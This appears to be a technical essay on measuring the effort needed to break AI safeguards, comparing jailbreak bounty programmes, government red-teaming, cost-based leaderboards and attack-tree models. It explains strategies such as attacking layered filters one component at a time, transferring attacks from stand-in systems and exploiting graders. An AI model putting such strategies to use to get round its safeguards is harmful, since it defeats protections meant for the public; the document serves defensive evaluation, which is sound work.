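Even a change to the instructions can stop particular attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions, then let the attacker adapt as before. The attacker's successes fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 contests. They fell from 23 to 0 out of 90 in two scenarios with an invented authority, but stayed at 18 out of 45 in the password scenario. Because the paragraph addressed one weakness but not another, the size of the overall drop, from 41% to 26%, depends on how many scenarios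 of each kind the testers included.

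## Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard

Two systems with the same attack success rate can take different amounts of work to break, as Nasr and colleagues showed by counting queries. Testers can measure this difference by reporting attack effort, meaning the attempts, time, skill, computing power and money an attack takes.

An effort curve F(e) gives the probability that a specified kind of attacker has broken the safeguard after spending effort e. The curve starts at zero and never falls. An attack success rate is one point on this curve, at the level of effort the testers chose.

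### Effort in place of operating time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues tentatively proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker makes before a breach, much as reliability engineering measures the operating time before a failure. Time is a poor measure of security because a system that nobody attacks for a year hasn't shown that it can resist attack, and an attacker may prepare for months without touching the system.

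The counterpart of a machine's mean time to failure is then the mean effort to breach, the area between the effort curve and the line F = 1:

mean effort = ∫ (1 − F(e)) de, from zero to infinity.

If the chance of a breach per unit of effort is a constant h, known as the hazard, then the probability of a breach by effort e is F(e) = 1 − exp(−he), and the mean effort to breach is 1/h. This is the motor's survival formula with effort in place of hours.

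The mean can mislead in two ways. With a constant hazard and a mean of 100 hours, 10% of attackers succeed within 10.5 hours, so a developer facing many attackers should worry more about the start of the curve than its mean. And if one attacker in ten would never succeed, the mean is infinite, even if the other nine need only an hour each. The whole curve is therefore more useful than any single number taken from it.

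In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior* (1997), Jonsson and Olovsson looked for such a pattern in experiments where students broke into a university computer system. They divided an attacker's work into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeeded. In the standard phase, they tried standard attacks and succeeded far more often. In the third phase, they had run out of standard attacks and had to invent new ones, and Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to become rare again. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard predicts. The reliability formulas may therefore work for that phase, but they don't account for the slower phases before and after it.

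### Safes, security certificates and ciphers

Other fields have rated protection by effort for decades. The American testing company UL gives a safe the rating TL-15 if its door withstands a skilled attack with common hand tools, drills and similar equipment for 15 minutes. For TL-30, the time is 30 minutes and the tools also include power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe. The owner can use the rating to work out how soon a guard or the police must arrive. The rating applies only to the tools on the list, and it doesn't include a probability that a burglar will get in.

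Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, combines several kinds of effort in one score. Evaluators add up points for the time an attack takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. In the scheme's general method, an attack that takes up to a day gets 0 points for time, and one that takes more than six months gets 19. An expert attacker adds 6 points and a layman adds none. A total below 10 falls in the lowest band, "basic".

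An expert who breaks an AI safeguard through the public interface, with an ordinary computer and public information, would score 6 whether it took ten minutes or an afternoon. The scale is too coarse for most of the AI results below, but it shows how little effort those attacks took by the standards of certified products. For smart cards, evaluators score finding an attack separately from carrying it out, because repeating a known attack can take much less effort than discovering it.

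Cryptographers bound the success of every attacker with given resources. They call a scheme (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who computes for at most time t succeeds with probability above ε. Suppose the only way to attack a cipher with a 128-bit key is to guess. After 2⁸⁰ guesses, the attacker has found the key with probability 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸, or about 1 in 280 trillion. This is a ceiling on the effort curve as long as nobody finds a better method than guessing. Nobody has a comparable argument for a language model's safeguards, so testers have to estimate the curve from attacks that people have tried.

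### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published two such measurements in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system and over 7 hours for another released six months later. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so asking only whether a safeguard could be broken would have shown no progress.

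The roughly 40-fold increase compares two different tasks, however. The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the work of discovering the vulnerability, and breaking the second system would take less than 7 hours if someone published the new jailbreak.

There is also only one time for each system. If both times came from exponential distributions with the same mean, the second would be at least r times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + r). The ratio of 7 hours to 10 minutes is 42, which gives a probability of 1/43, or 2.3%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although AISI chose this pair as an example, which makes a large ratio less surprising. The size of the improvement is far less certain. If the times are exponentially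 distributed but the means can differ, a 95% interval for the ratio of the means runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (which attacks systems to test them), calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) shows how much it depends on the target. Breaking one model took his team about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. A single figure for the first model's safeguards could therefore overstate the time needed for other harmful requests by a factor of about 30.

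Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in defences, such as separate filters, rather than to more capable models. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance in a public attack competition. The GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a developer can't expect a new model to be harder to break just because it is better at science.

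AISI's results from 2026 are similar in size. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how effective the final version was. The six-hour figure applies to the earlier safeguards, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a time for the updated ones.

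### No universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours

Anthropic instead invited many people to attack one system. The system used Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs against written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month programme with 183 active participants, who knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

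They submitted 113 reports. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. By this standard, no report answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, no report answered more than five.

Sharma and colleagues summarise the work as "over 3,000" hours, which is close to the low end of their estimate (mean 4,720 hours, 90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They divided the usage logs into short periods, counted those in which each participant was active, and calibrated the totals against the hours participants reported. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

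An analyst can turn a test without breaks into an upper limit on the hazard. If the hazard is a constant h per hour, the probability of no break in T hours is exp(−hT). The largest h that is still consistent with the result, at the 95% level, makes this probability 0.05:

exp(−hT) = 0.05, so h = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

For 3,000 hours, the limit is 0.001 universal jailbreaks per hour, or one per 1,000 hours. For the mean estimate of 4,720 hours, the limit is one per 1,570 hours.

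From 3 to 10 February 2025, a public challenge let anyone attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two participants used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

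The later break is consistent with the earlier limit. At a hazard of 0.001 per hour, the chance of at least one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is 1 − exp(−3.7), or 98%. So 3,000 hours without a break did not rule out that a slightly larger public test would almost certainly find one. The measured rate in the challenge, one per 3,700 hours, is well below the limit.

The next table gives the limits for these tests and for the 2026 successor described below. The challenge had one break, so its limit uses 4.74 instead of 3 in the formula.

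| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | 95% upper limit on the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programme, rounded low estimate | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| First programme, mean estimate | 4,720 | 0 | 1 per 1,570 hours |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| 2026 successor | 1,736 | 0 | 1 per 580 hours |

The successor's developers consider it the most robust of the systems they compared, but it has the weakest guarantee in the table because people spent less time attacking it. The guarantee depends on how much testing a safeguard has had as well as how strong it is, so a developer who improves a safeguard and tests it briefly may end up with a weaker guarantee.

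The conditions also differed. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. And although Anthropic would normally update the classifiers when it noticed an attack, it deliberately didn't do so during the challenge. The first programme tested a prototype so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its 3,000 hours are weak evidence of how hard it would be to break a version practical enough to deploy.

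### Why pooled hours can mislead

The limit of 3/T assumes that every hour of effort is equally likely to succeed, regardless of who spends it or how much they have already learned. The challenge casts doubt on this assumption, because nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days and all four successes came on the sixth and seventh. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling on the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Effort may have risen after Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, and participants may have exchanged ideas. But the pattern also fits Jonsson and Olovsson's learning phase, in which attackers work for a long time with little success.

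Because attackers learn, it matters how the hours are divided among people. The first programme's 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant. Suppose an attacker needs 30 hours to learn how the classifiers behave, and then averages one jailbreak per 10 hours. If 183 people each stop after 26 hours, none of them will succeed, and the formula gives a limit of about one break per 1,600 hours. But a single person who keeps going will succeed after 40 hours on average.

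The threshold of 30 hours is plausible. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the earlier design in a version strict enough to be useful without refusing large amounts of ordinary traffic. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which by their own account took an average of 27 hours each. The average participant in the first programme would have stopped after about that long.

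The 2026 study compares four systems, mainly by the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks per query sent by attackers. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
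| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version of that filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final system first uses very little compute to check the model's internal activity, then sends suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took its finder 30 hours.

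The ranking in the table is plausible, but the counts are too small to establish it. If the final system were as weak as the earlier design, attackers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final system and the two before it could easily be chance. Anthropic also changed the prizes and replaced four of the eight questions before it tested the last two systems, so the four rows don't describe identical tests.

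Attackers worked on the final system for a total of 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which gives 1,736 hours per break. The person who found it worked for only 30 hours. One break isn't enough to show which figure better represents the effort needed. If every attacker had the same constant chance of success per hour, 1,736 hours would be the right estimate of the mean effort to breach, and the attacker who succeeded after 30 hours would just have been lucky. If a few attackers are much better than the rest, 30 hours may be typical for them, while most of the other 1,706 hours came from people with little chance of success.

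AISI's 7 hours and Anthropic's 3,000 hours aren't comparable. AISI reports how long its own experts took to succeed, while Anthropic reports the total time a crowd worked, including everyone who failed. These figures would differ greatly even if both groups had attacked the same system, so they don't show that Anthropic's safeguard was over 400 times stronger.

A large group of participants can also miss attacks that experts find. No participant in Anthropic's paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A limit computed from the programme alone would have been correct for its participants but misleading about the attackers who mattered most.

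The solution is to draw a separate effort curve for each kind of attacker. Suppose that 5% of the people in a test are experts, each with a constant hazard of 1 break per 20 hours, and the others never succeed. After 20 hours each, 63% of the experts have broken the safeguard, but only 3% of the whole group have. With more effort, the pooled curve flattens out at 5% because nearly all the experts have already succeeded, which can make the safeguard look as if it had become unbreakable. Drawing separate curves takes many experts and several independent breaks for each system, but developers usually repair a weakness after the first break.

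### What counts as a break

The effort also depends on what the attacker has to obtain. Sharma and colleagues found that their participants often exploited the scoring instead of the safeguard, either by making a question sound so harmless that the answer was of little use or by producing very long answers that touched on many scored points. The hours spent on such attacks reflect the scoring rules more than the strength of the classifiers.

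Even a genuine jailbreak may make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA questions, and it scored 74% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32% under a second. An attacker who needs correct answers at every step of a long process would gain much less from the second attack than from the first. The attacker might also keep working to find a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact, and the recorded hours don't include that further work.

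Prizes affect when participants stop trying. In the first programme, participants earned money once they obtained half the detail an unprotected model would give, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have led to stronger attacks. For the later systems, Anthropic raised the maximum prize to $35,000 and paid more for detailed answers. An attacker who expects to gain more than that from a harmful answer could rationally work longer than any participant did, and the test doesn't measure how the safeguards perform against that much effort.

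### Effort in dollars

Money is a common unit for labour, computing and access. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used it in July 2026 to compare four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into components and automatically recombines them. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts and calculated how much an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

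For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every subject tested, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks alone. Developing an attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this method would probably cost more than $14,000.

This comparison avoids some of the problems above. The same automated attacker targeted every model, so differences in skill between testers can't explain a more than 200-fold gap. FAR.AI also reports how much effort it spent trying to break the two models it did not break.

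The $14,000 limit applies to only one method, much as a TL-30 rating applies to only one list of tools. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and it says its main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort of their own. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

AISI's work on GPT-5.6 suggests how much an expert can lower the cost of a break. Penligent, a security company, summarises OpenAI's system card as reporting that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000, a seventh of FAR.AI's $14,000 minimum. Both results can be true, because before releasing the model, OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI had reported. But AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones, so $14,000 isn't a reliable estimate of what a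 break would cost every attacker.

Many developers' figures can't be converted into dollars or hours. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may be real and large, but an analyst can't tell from a refusal rate on a set of attacks how long someone would need to find a new attack that works.

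### When an hour buys more

A safe's rating stays useful because it lists the tools used in the test. If a better drill comes onto the market, the owner knows that a 15-minute rating no longer applies to a burglar who has one. Attackers of AI safeguards get better tools every few months, so an estimate of the hours needed to break a safeguard also needs to list the tools used.

The experts at AISI already automate much of their work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test in which a system refused to give instructions for making a lethal mixture. The red team's software then sent it thousands of questions until it gave the instructions. An hour of Davies's time in such a test includes a lot of work by machines. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.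 Two equally skilled people who worked equally long would have very different effort curves if only one of them had that technique.

Computing can be a cheap way to improve an attacker. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes experiments at Princeton University with an AI agent that solves hacking exercises. The researchers raised the agent's success rate by more than 40% over its starting level with relatively simple methods, such as letting it retry and revising its instructions after failures. This took eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and cost about $36. Wei recommends plotting success against computing cost, which amounts to an effort curve for the agent.

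This experiment measured how much better the agent became at hacking, not how hard it is to break an AI safeguard, so the $36 isn't the price of a jailbreak. But it does show that testers who try an unmodified agent only once may badly underestimate what an attacker could do with it for the same amount of money. Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, in which Gemini 4 Argon broke models that weaker attackers couldn't, suggest that testers could also underestimate attacks on safeguards themselves.

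Automation probably won't reduce every kind of effort equally. Wei notes that an agent in a hacking exercise can tell whether it got in and use that signal to improve. An attacker who wants instructions for a chemical weapon has no such signal, and Anthropic made the same point about its grader. A hundredfold increase in attempts helps him less if he can't tell which answers are correct. As automation improves, the effort measured in tests with instant feedback may therefore fall faster than the effort a real attacker needs in chemistry.

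Defenders can automate the search too. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100, an older chip, automatically searching for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years of computing on one chip, and far more than the human effort in any of the tests above, but it can't go into the formula 3/T. The search was meant to find jailbreaks so that OpenAI could fix them, so it wasn't a period without breaks, and an hour of machine search isn't equivalent to an hour of an expert's work. AISI found weaknesses in every round of testing, which shows that a huge amount of one kind of effort can miss weaknesses that a small amount of another kind will find.

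Davies expects dedicated attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve, which makes comparisons over time hard to interpret. AISI needed over seven hours to break the biology safeguards on the stronger of its two systems in 2025, and six hours to break the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 in 2026. Even ignoring the difference in subject, the similar times could mean that safeguards had stopped improving, or that safeguards and attackers had improved at about the same pace. To tell which, testers would also have to attack the older system with the newer methods. If that took only half an hour, GPT-5.5's six hours would represent a substantial improvement.

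## Several safeguards in combination

An attacker may have to get past a model's trained refusal as well as filters on its inputs and outputs. In a fault tree, these layers feed an AND gate, which multiplies their failure probabilities. A developer may also have to protect several routes to the same harm, which feed an OR gate. When the inputs are attack success rates, the gate calculations are correct only for some attackers.

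### Two safeguards behind an AND gate

Suppose two safeguards each let through 5% of attempts. If they fail independently, 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05) get past both. If every attempt has that same chance of success, an attacker needs 1/0.0025 = 400 attempts on average to get through once.

That figure assumes he starts afresh each time. Suppose instead that he can tell which safeguard stopped an attempt, and can keep whatever got him past the first. He needs about 20 attempts for the first safeguard. After that, every attempt reaches the second, and he needs about 20 more. His total is about 20 + 20 = 40 attempts, a tenth of what the AND gate implies. Effort adds where the tree multiplies probabilities, and the gap widens with every layer:

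| Safeguards, each letting through 5% | Average attempts, starting afresh each time | Average attempts, one safeguard at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 60 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 80 |

Many attackers will fall between the two columns, because what defeats one safeguard can make it harder to defeat the next. If the part of the attack that beat the first safeguard works only half the time once the attacker adds something to beat the second, the second stage takes 40 attempts instead of 20, for a total of 60. If it works a tenth of the time, the total is 220. An analyst can't predict this interference from the separate success rates, so she has to test the safeguards together.

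### A layered system under attack

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open model, and attacked the system with requests that have no innocent use. They favoured the defender by setting the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded against their best filters.

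| Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed attack that ignores the filters | 0% |
| Prepares the attack on a stand-in system | 33% |
| Can tell which component blocked each attempt | 71% |

Adding filters cut the fixed attack's success rate from more than 71% of requests to zero. The strongest attack on the filtered system succeeded on 71%, still less often than the fixed attack did without filters, partly because its own components interfered with one another. That 71% comes from the best of four finished versions of the attack. But layers are not enough by themselves, since many systems that McKenzie and colleagues built from existing open filters did badly even against simple fixed attacks.

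The difference between 33% and 71% doesn't isolate the value of knowing which component blocked an attempt. Preparing the stronger attack took 507 hours on H100 chips, compared with 15 for the transferred one, or about $2,300 compared with $70 at the $4.50 an hour implied by Wei's hacking experiments. To save time, the researchers also chose among candidates for the transferred attack by testing them on the target's components, so 33% isn't the rate for an attacker with no access to the target. They note that the transferred attack would have failed against an output filter that reads the answer as the model writes it.

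They recommend making all refusals look alike, so that an attacker can't tell which component was responsible. In the example with two safeguards, this could raise the average number of attempts from 40 to as many as 400, whereas adding a third safeguard would add only 20 if the attacker could still tell the safeguards' refusals apart. The transferred attack shows the limit of this advice, because an attacker with a similar system of his own can get feedback from it without the developer ever seeing those attempts.

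The evidence comes from one open model of moderate size, but McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in the safeguards of two commercial systems, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, by attacking components separately.

### Common causes and the beta factor

The simplest way to model common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several redundant parts, uses a single extra number, the beta factor (β).

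β is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause which disables all the redundant parts at once. If each of two parts fails with probability p, a common cause disables both with probability βp. Each part also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. The probability that both fail is then approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

For p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007, or 0.7%, nearly three times the 0.25% for independent parts. The common cause matters far more when the parts are more reliable. For p = 0.001 and the same β, the result is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million for independent parts. Adding parts of the same kind doesn't help much, because the common cause disables them too. A third safeguard would lower the 0.7% only to 0.5%.

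An attack that transfers from one filter to another resembles a common cause of failure. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, 12% of the trials succeeded. If 5% of attempts get past one safeguard and 12% of those also get past the other, then 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.6% of attempts get past both, which corresponds to a β of about 0.08. This is only an illustration, because Jain and colleagues compared whole models, not layers of one system.

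To estimate how often people who copy attacks from a list will succeed, an analyst can run the list against the whole system and count what gets through, without needing β. If five of 100 prompts beat the first filter and five beat the second, anywhere from zero to five could beat both, so a user who picks prompts at random would succeed between 0% and 5% of the time. Only testing the prompts against both filters together can narrow that range.

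An attacker changes β by choosing prompts deliberately. The prompt injection benchmark used for Claude Opus 5 contains attacks that were selected because they worked across several models, and a β calculated from them would be much higher than one calculated from random attempts. Engineers can estimate β from records of parts that failed together, because accidental causes such as electrical fires aren't chosen for their ability to disable both pumps.

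Engineers reduce common causes of failure by using parts of different designs. McKenzie and colleagues similarly advise developers to use filters that differ from any model an attacker is likely to have. Their results suggest that using a different base model may not be enough, since they prepared the transferred attack on filters built from Qwen3 and used it against filters built from Google's Gemma 2.

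A more serious limitation of the beta factor is that an attacker who works on one safeguard at a time doesn't need a shared weakness. In the example that took about 40 attempts, the two safeguards could be unrelated, with β equal to zero. A single number for dependence can correct the estimate for attacks that happen to beat both safeguards, but the attacker needs 40 attempts instead of 400 because of what they learn along the way.

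### The weakest route through an OR gate

Suppose an attacker can reach the same harmful result by three routes, with success rates of 1%, 1% and 10% per attempt. Testers who spread their attacks evenly will report a rate of 4%. An attacker who picks the weakest route succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who tries every route once has a 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 11.8% chance of success, which is the figure the fault tree's OR gate gives.

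The choice between these numbers affects what a developer fixes first. Completely blocking both 1% routes lowers the testers' average from 4% to 3.3%, but an attacker who uses the weakest route still succeeds 10% of the time. Halving the success rate on that route lowers the average to 2.3% and the attacker's rate to 5%.

Keeping the weak route secret adds little protection. An attacker who knows which route is weak needs ten attempts on average, while one who picks a route at random each time needs 25.

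In the two-stage designs of Cunningham and colleagues, a first check that takes little computing passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. The two stages form an OR gate, because a harmful answer gets out if either stage misses it. If each stage independently misses 5% of harmful answers, together they miss 9.75%, whereas two filters that could each block an answer would miss 0.25%. The two-stage design saves computing and refuses fewer harmless requests, because it blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it.

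### Attack trees

Security engineers have adapted the fault tree to model attacks. Weiss introduced threat logic trees in 1991, and the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999 under the name attack trees. The top event is the attacker's goal, and the events at the bottom are, in Schneier's words, "different ways of achieving that goal" (quoted in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, 2025).

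*Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that attack trees and fault trees are mathematically the same without numbers. Both reduce to a list of the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. They differ once an analyst adds numbers, because attack trees often use cost, time or skill where fault trees use probability. If two steps cost €3 and €7, an attacker pays €10 when both are needed and €3 when either is enough. Times also add when an attacker does one step after the other, such as switching off an alarm and quietening a dog. An attack tree that uses average attempts therefore gives 20 + 20 = 40 for the two safeguards.

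For probabilities, the AND gates of the two trees agree but the OR gates don't. In an attack tree, an OR gate usually takes the highest of its inputs, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the most promising route. Budde and colleagues give an example in which the same tree yields 0.35 as an attack tree and 0.455 as a fault tree. These values arise, for instance, if an attacker needs one step that succeeds with probability 0.7 and either of two others, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3:

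- Attack tree: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- Fault tree: 0.7 × [1 − (0.5 × 0.7)] = 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455.

Neither rule suits every attacker. Taking the highest value is right for an attacker who knows the best route and tries it once, but it underestimates the danger from one who tries the second route when the first fails. *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, by Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues, surveyed six methods that combine attack trees with fault trees and found that none distinguished between the two OR gates in its calculations.

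### Order, adaptation and repeated attempts

Willemson (2010) pointed out that nearly all attack-tree models, including Schneier's, ignored the order of the attacker's steps, and he called this unrealistic. Suppose an attack needs two steps. Step A costs $1 and works 5% of the time, and step B costs $10 and works 50% of the time. The attacker gains $100 if both work. The table compares four ways to proceed.

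| What the attacker does | Chance of success | Average cost | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both steps at once | 2.5% | $11.00 | −$8.50 |
| Tries B, then A if B worked | 2.5% | $10.50 | −$8.00 |
| Tries A, then B if A worked | 2.5% | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Repeats each step until it works | 100% | $40.00 | $60.00 |

An AND gate gives 2.5% for each of the first three attackers, although only one of them makes a profit. Models in which the attacker launches everything at once are called parallel. In *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson let the attacker take the steps in order and drop any that earlier results have made pointless. In *Attack trees with sequential conjunction*, Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues formally defined an AND gate whose steps must happen in sequence.

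Lenin (2015) reviews these models in *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*. In the serial model, the attacker fixes the order of his steps in advance, while in a fully adaptive model he chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Making the models more realistic made the calculation harder, and even for the parallel model, exact results were practical only for trees with up to about 30 basic events.

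Assuming unlimited repetition makes the calculation easier. A step that costs C and succeeds with probability p can be treated as one that costs C/p and always succeeds. In the table, A then costs 1/0.05 = $20 and B costs 10/0.5 = $20. No real attacker can repeat a step forever, but Lenin argues that exaggerating the attacker's powers is the safe choice. If an attack isn't profitable for someone with unlimited attempts, it won't be profitable for a weaker attacker either. The analyst therefore gets an upper limit on the attacker's profit instead of a failure probability. This limit holds only for the attacks in the tree, and it is less useful against people who don't attack for money.

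The early repetition model overestimated the defender's protection in one respect, because it assumed that an attacker who is caught has to stop. Suppose each attempt on one of the 5% safeguards gets through 5% of the time, leads to a ban 5% of the time and otherwise fails. The attacker then gets past each safeguard before a ban with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.5, and past both with probability 0.25. Multiplying the probabilities works again, but they are now probabilities per account, and the result is a hundred times the 0.25% per attempt. Lenin objects that attackers who are caught may carry on. An attacker who opens a new account still knows how to get past the first safeguard, so he succeeds after about 40 attempts and loses about two accounts to bans.

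### Trees that combine attacks and failures

Some events require both an accident and an attack. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) presents a tree that includes both as basic events. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) develops a version that assigns probabilities to component failures and costs to attack steps. It lists the attacker's best strategies and shows how likely the attacker is to succeed for each amount spent, which comes close to an effort curve.

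His example has two components, and the system goes down if either is disabled. A component is disabled only if it fails by accident, which has probability 0.5, and the attacker also carries out an attack on it, which costs 10. If the attacker must act before knowing what has failed, he can spend 10 for a 50% chance of success or 20 for a 75% chance. If he can look first, he attacks only a component that has already failed, so he has a 75% chance while spending at most 10, and 7.5 on average. The tree and its numbers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from what the attacker knows.

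The same applies to a filter that is out of service 1% of the time. For a user who sends one request at a random moment, the outage adds 1% to the filter's failure probability. An attacker who can see when the filter is down waits for that moment, so for him the failure probability is 1. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method can represent either person if the analyst specifies what each can observe. Like most fault-tree analysis, it assumes that the accidental failures are independent.

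### Where the numbers come from

Attack trees can represent an attacker who chooses, waits and learns, so they correct several errors in the fault tree's gates. But the models in Lenin's review need more inputs than a fault tree does. An analyst has to estimate what success is worth to the attacker and, for every step, the cost, the chance of success, the chance of being caught and the penalty.

Budde and colleagues say the probabilities of basic attack steps are very hard to know. Stoelinga and colleagues say past data has little value because hackers keep changing their targets and strategies. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) cites a similar view from Brooke and Paige, who adapted fault trees to computer security in 2003.

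Bryant (2025) is more optimistic in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, although he calls these probabilities perhaps the most difficult part of the process. He prefers historical data, then simple statistical models built from expert surveys, then direct expert judgement. For a drone system, he starts from 83 confirmed cases of American insiders leaking information between 1985 and 2017. He assumes that nine out of ten such insiders were never caught, and estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that any given person is one. With 200 operators, the probability that at least one is such an insider is 0.002.

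That estimate's main weakness is that it describes recruitment under past conditions. If the drone's designers close the easier routes, an enemy has more reason to recruit an operator, and the 0.002 may rise. Bryant leaves it to intelligence experts to judge which attack the enemy will choose. He still has a good reason to use numbers. Testers can check a forecast of 7% against a series of trials, but they can't check a forecast of "medium".

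Automation can hide the difficulty. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds attack-fault trees for systems such as drones. The software fills in the attack probabilities from a public score that estimates how likely criminals are to exploit a known software vulnerability in the year after its disclosure, and it treats the time to a successful attack as exponentially distributed. A score of 30% would become a constant rate of 0.36 per year, which has the same form as a motor's failure rate.

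Such a rate may be reasonable for a drone that faces the same background of attacks as everyone else's equipment, but it is little help in estimating the risk from an enemy who wants to bring down this particular drone. Pekaric and colleagues leave out attacker profiles by default because experts would have to write them by hand and inaccurate profiles could create a false sense of security. Users can still add them.

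For an AI system, the basic events of an attack tree would be steps such as "get past the input filter", each labeled with the effort it would take a specified kind of attacker. Testers can measure the effort for the filter if the developer lets them attack it separately. Adding up the efforts for all the steps gives only an estimate for the whole system. The estimate will be too low if the steps interfere with one another, as they did in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, and too high if a single attack gets past several layers at once.

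## Optimization pressure without a human attacker

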